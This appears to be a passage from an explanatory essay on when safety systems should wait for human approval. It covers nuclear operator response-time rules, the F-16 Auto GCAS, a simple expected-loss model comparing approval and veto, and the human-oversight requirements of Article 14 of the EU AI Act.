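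ONR accepts shorter times for simple tasks. A crane driver, for example, is already in control of the load, has few possible faults to consider and can make the crane safe by stopping it. The 30 minutes are mainly for diagnosis, and the driver has almost nothing to diagnose.

### The minutes in different countries

| Rule or practice | Control-room action | Action elsewhere in the plant |
|---|---|---|
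| UK | 30 minutes | No fixed total, but generally 30 minutes for diagnosis |
| WENRA, the western European regulators' association | 30 minutes | Not given |
| International Atomic Energy Agency, as an example | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Canada | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| South Korea, in the licensing studies described below | 30 minutes | Not given |
| US standard of 1994, for one simple action | 7, 14 or 26 minutes | Not given |

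Canada's regulator, CNSC, applies its times to equipment that is already installed. If staff have to fetch equipment from on-site storage, the designer can normally count on it only after eight hours.

The same number of minutes can also describe different limits, because the count can start at different points. WENRA counts from the start of the accident, whereas the UK counts from when the operators receive an indication of it. If an alarm takes five minutes to sound, the two methods differ by five minutes. When an industry paper cited response times of 15 and 30 minutes, staff at the US regulator asked what the minutes were counted from (NRC (2008)).

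The American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, calculates a time for each action. Designers were to use its first edition, from 1984, to choose between operators and automatic protection at an early stage, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, give the figures from the 1994 edition. The allowance depends on how often engineers expect the event:

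| Expected frequency | Diagnosis | Time to act |
|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 minutes | 1 minute, plus 1 for each manipulation |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 minutes | 3 minutes, plus 1 for each manipulation |
| Rarer | 20 minutes | 5 minutes, plus 1 for each manipulation |

A manipulation is a single step, such as opening a valve. A rare accident that needs three manipulations would require 20 + 5 + 3 = 28 minutes, close to the 30 minutes used elsewhere. A common event that needs only one would require seven minutes.

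The choice of rule can greatly change how quickly operators are assumed to respond to the same fault. Lee and colleagues describe a break in a pipe that carries water out of the reactor's cooling system. Korean safety studies assumed that operators would respond after 30 minutes, while the US regulator had accepted 10 minutes for the American design on which the Korean plants were based. The standard would give seven or 14 minutes, depending on how often engineers expected such a break. Lee and colleagues, who worked for a Korean power-plant engineering company, argued that 30 minutes was too cautious.

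The standard's figures come from simulator measurements, so they have a better empirical basis than the 30-minute convention, but outsiders could not easily check them. In 1995 the US regulator's advisory committee on reactor safety (ACRS) advised against using the 1994 edition to settle the question of automation, because its technical basis was not available for review. ACRS repeated the concern in its *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000). The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate and keep track of the times.

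### Replacing automation with people

US regulators have sometimes allowed operator actions in less than 30 minutes. The 2008 industry paper lists several approved actions with a limit of less than 15 minutes, including starting an emergency water supply after some pipe breaks. But regulators object when a plant replaces an automatic action with a manual one without good evidence that people can do it in time.

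NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes such a case at the Salem plant in New Jersey. After a small leak, operators would have had 11.3 minutes to switch the emergency pumps from a tank to recirculated water. The company tested crews on a simulator, but it could not reproduce the most important valve failure, and the analysis did not allow for time lost to operators' mistakes. The notice also quotes a condition from ANSI/ANS-58.8, unrelated to speed, that a designer may give a safety action to an operator only if one wrong manipulation would not take the plant outside its design requirements.

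The regulator also considered requiring plants to automate more actions. In a 1982 estimate, it assumed that automatic controls would fail once in every 10,000 times they were needed, and that trained operators would fail once in 100 under the stress of the first response and once in 1,000 later. Automation would have cost about $72 million across 143 plants. The regulator thought a more rigorous analysis could raise or lower the benefit-to-cost ratio by a factor of 10 to 100. It closed the question in 2000 without new requirements because it judged that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern (NRC's *Item B-17*).

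### Taking control at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US Air Force F-16 fighters in 2014, leaves control with the pilot for as long as it can. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented or have passed out in a hard turn. Earlier systems only gave warnings, which could not help an unconscious pilot.

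Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. The system takes control only when the path is about to come within a set margin of the ground. It then performs the manoeuvre and gives control back. The pilot can override it.

The developers of Auto GCAS ranked avoiding a collision third, after not endangering the aircraft and not getting in the pilot's way. That order makes sense because pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Auto GCAS therefore waits until roughly 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the aircraft could still escape. Few pilots would deliberately wait that long to pull up, so an aircraft that reaches this point is probably in trouble. Asking for approval would use up the remaining time, since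 even a driver in a simulator takes 2.7 seconds on average to take over a car.

In 2016 a trainee F-16 pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft dived towards the ground. An instructor in another aircraft repeatedly called on the trainee to recover, but could do nothing else. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive.

The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. That is good evidence that it works when a pilot needs it, but a count of saves does not measure how often it takes control unnecessarily. False activations are also hard to recognise, because a pilot who meant to pull up a moment later can't prove it. Most would cause only a brief, unwanted climb, although that could be dangerous in close formation or under fire.

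Auto GCAS also has an easier identification problem than Patriot. The ground does not move, and engineers can map it in advance. The system has to determine where the aircraft is and where it is heading, but it never has to tell a friend from an enemy.

### A model of when approval pays

A simple model can combine speed with the quality of identification. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real system. Suppose a machine raises an alarm and is ready to act. The model uses these quantities:

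| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The chance that the alarm is real |
| q | The share of real cases in which approval comes too late |
| m | The share of timely real cases in which the person wrongly refuses |
| r | The share of false alarms that the person catches |
| Cm | The cost of a missed action |
| Cf | The cost of a false action |

If the machine acts alone, it handles every real danger but also acts on every false alarm, so the expected loss for each alarm is:

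loss without approval = (1 − p)Cf

With approval, some real dangers go unanswered, either because the person is late or because the person refuses. In return, the machine acts only on the false alarms that the person fails to catch:

loss with approval = p[q + (1 − q)m]Cm + (1 − p)(1 − r)Cf

Approval lowers the expected loss only if:

p[q + (1 − q)m]Cm < (1 − p)rCf

The left side is the harm that approval adds, and the right side is the harm it prevents. If p = 0.8, m = 0.05, r = 0.6 and both kinds of error are equally harmful, the right side is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The left side reaches that value when q is about 0.105, so approval does more harm than good once it comes too late in more than about one real case in ten.

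The next table changes one or two of these numbers at a time. In every row m stays at 0.05.

| Case | p | r | Cf / Cm | Approval stops paying when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.105 |
| More careful crew | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.184 |
| Crew that trusts the machine too much | 0.8 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.034 |
| Crew that catches very few errors | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| False action three times as costly | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.421 |
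| Few real alarms, but missing one is very costly | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.251 |

The third row roughly matches the students in the automation-bias experiment, who followed wrong advice about two-thirds of the time. With a crew like that, requiring approval is worthwhile only if it arrives in time in nearly every real case. In the fourth row, even instant approval doesn't help, because the crew's wrong refusals cancel out the benefit of the few mistakes it catches. Training or a better display could make approval worthwhile without making the crew faster.

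Increasing the harm from a false action has the opposite effect. If nobody can undo the action, as when a missile destroys an aircraft, a designer should accept many more late approvals to prevent a false one. If a false action does three times as much harm, approval is still worth requiring when 40 per cent of real cases get an answer too late.

### When a veto is better than approval

A designer can test a veto with the same numbers. Suppose the person is late in 20 per cent of cases, whether the alarm is real or false, and that leaving time for a veto does not delay the action past its deadline. With equal costs, the expected losses for each alarm, as a fraction of that cost, are:

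| Arrangement | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Machine acts alone | 0.200 |
| Person must approve | 0.256 |
| Person can veto | 0.136 |

The veto does best here because most alarms are real. When a person with a veto is late, the machine acts, which is usually right. When a person who must approve is late, the machine does nothing, which is usually wrong. (A late answer to a false alarm does prevent a mistake. The table counts that benefit, which the simpler formula for approval leaves out.)

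A veto can still do harm if missed actions are costly enough. It lowers the expected loss only if:

pmCm < (1 − p)rCf

If a missed action and a false one do equal harm, the left side is 0.04 and the right side 0.12, so the veto helps. If a missed action does 100 times as much harm, the left side rises to 4, and people's occasional wrong vetoes do far more harm than their correct ones prevent. That supports ONR's rule that operators must not be able to switch off a safety system that is working correctly, since a reactor without cooling can melt, which is much worse than the expense of an unnecessary shutdown.

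The model treats q, m and r as fixed, although they affect one another. Someone who takes longer to check an alarm will probably catch more false ones but also be late more often. The model also assumes that the machine always succeeds when it acts, but interceptors can miss. Weighing the harms is partly a moral and political judgement. Engineers can estimate how often a crew is late, but they have no special authority to decide how many aircraft a defended base is worth.

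### How the three fields compare

| | Power-line protection | Missile defence | Trading halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time budget | Often 0.1 to 0.25 seconds near a large generator | Seconds to a few minutes | Seconds in a flash crash, minutes or hours in a slower fall |
| Who sets the conditions | Engineers, under reliability standards | Designers set how the system classifies targets, and commanders choose the mode and firing rules | Exchanges, with the regulator's approval |
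| Who triggers the action | The relay | A crew member, or the system in automatic mode | Usually the exchange's computer |
| Who can veto it | Nobody in time | The crew, if they recognise the mistake in time | Nobody, once prices meet the conditions |
| Who restores normal service | Automatic equipment first, then operators | The crew and commanders | The exchange, usually through an auction |
| Can anyone undo a false action? | Usually, unless it starts a cascade | Not after the interceptor hits | Mostly, but investors can't recover the trades they missed |

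The case for automation is clearest in power-line protection. The critical clearing time is often shorter than a person's reaction time, so q is close to 1 and an approval step would leave nearly every dangerous fault uncleared. Relays are also right far more often than they are wrong, and operators can usually restore a line that tripped by mistake. But the harm from a wrong trip depends on the state of the grid, which a fixed relay setting can't allow for. On a quiet day the harm may be trivial, while in August 2003 wrong trips helped to spread a blackout.

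Automation can be justified even when a system is poor at identifying real problems, if a mistaken action does little harm. In trading halts, for example, a price band can't distinguish a computer error from an accurate response to bad news, but a mistaken pause normally lasts only five minutes.

Missile defence is the hardest of the three cases to decide, because time is short and a false action can kill people. The balance can also change within hours, because p is high during a mass attack and low in a quiet week. Commanders therefore need to be able to change modes, and crews need to know which mode they are in.

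### Why speed is not enough

The model has a third option besides acting alone and asking for approval, which is to leave the machine switched off. In that case every real danger causes harm, and the expected loss is pCm. A machine that acts alone does better than this only if:

pCm > (1 − p)Cf

This condition does not include the speed of the danger. A fast threat may make human approval useless, but automatic action is better than doing nothing only if the machine is right often enough, given the harm its mistakes cause.

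Suppose p is 0.8 and a false action does ten times as much harm as a missed one. Letting the machine act alone then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, while leaving it off has an expected loss of 0.8. Even a crew that always answers instantly reduces the loss only to 0.84, still more than leaving the machine off, because it lets through 40 per cent of the false alarms. The designer should improve identification before letting the machine act at all.

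Patriot's record in Iraq is a reminder that p can be very low. Its screens showed hundreds of false missiles and it engaged nine real ones, so the last row of the table of cases, where one alarm in 25 is real, may be closer to its situation than the first. In that row missing a missile costs 50 times as much as a false shot, yet approval still pays until about a quarter of real cases get a late answer. (The crews and the system rejected nearly all of those false tracks, so the actual crews may have done better than the 60 per cent assumed.)

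When a machine is fast but unreliable at identification, designers can sometimes automate only the part of the response that does little harm. C-RAM's sirens need no approval, even where a soldier has to authorise the gun. Designers can also try to give people more time to act, as nuclear designers do with larger water tanks. An earlier radar warning gives an air-defence crew more time, and a grid with more shunt reactors already connected would have given Spanish operators more time in 2025.

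### What the EU's AI Act requires

The same problem arises under the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that serve as safety components in managing and operating the electricity supply.

Most existing relays probably fall outside these rules. The Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, and its introduction excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. A relay that trips at a current chosen by an engineer is therefore excluded, but one that had learned from data to recognise faults could be covered.

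Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice abnormal behaviour, and interpret, disregard or override its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The article specifically mentions automation bias. Elsewhere, the Act requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

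Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. It requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it in only one case, the remote identification of people by their faces or other biometric data, and that rule has exceptions. It has no equivalent rule for electricity. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, degree of autonomy and context of use, which leaves room for equipment that acts before anyone could respond.

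An AI relay that clears a fault in 50 milliseconds could therefore probably comply. Engineers could test it in advance, monitor its behaviour over many operations, and disable it if it began to trip wrongly. Operators could reverse a wrong trip by reconnecting the line. But nobody could override a trip in time, so if a regulator read the article as requiring that a person be able to stop every action, it would in effect ban AI from this task.

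A stop button is often a safe way to halt a machine, but using one to switch off a protective relay leaves a power line unprotected. Article 14 requires the system to halt in a safe state, which here would probably mean handing over to a conventional relay or disconnecting the line. The designer would have to build this in, because an operator who presses the button in an emergency will not have time to arrange it.

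The Act would not resolve this question for missile defence or trading halts, because it exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes and does not include trading halts in its list of high-risk uses.

The rules for high-risk uses such as electricity supply were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. In general, they will cover a system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly, so older AI equipment could remain in use on the grid without meeting Article 14.
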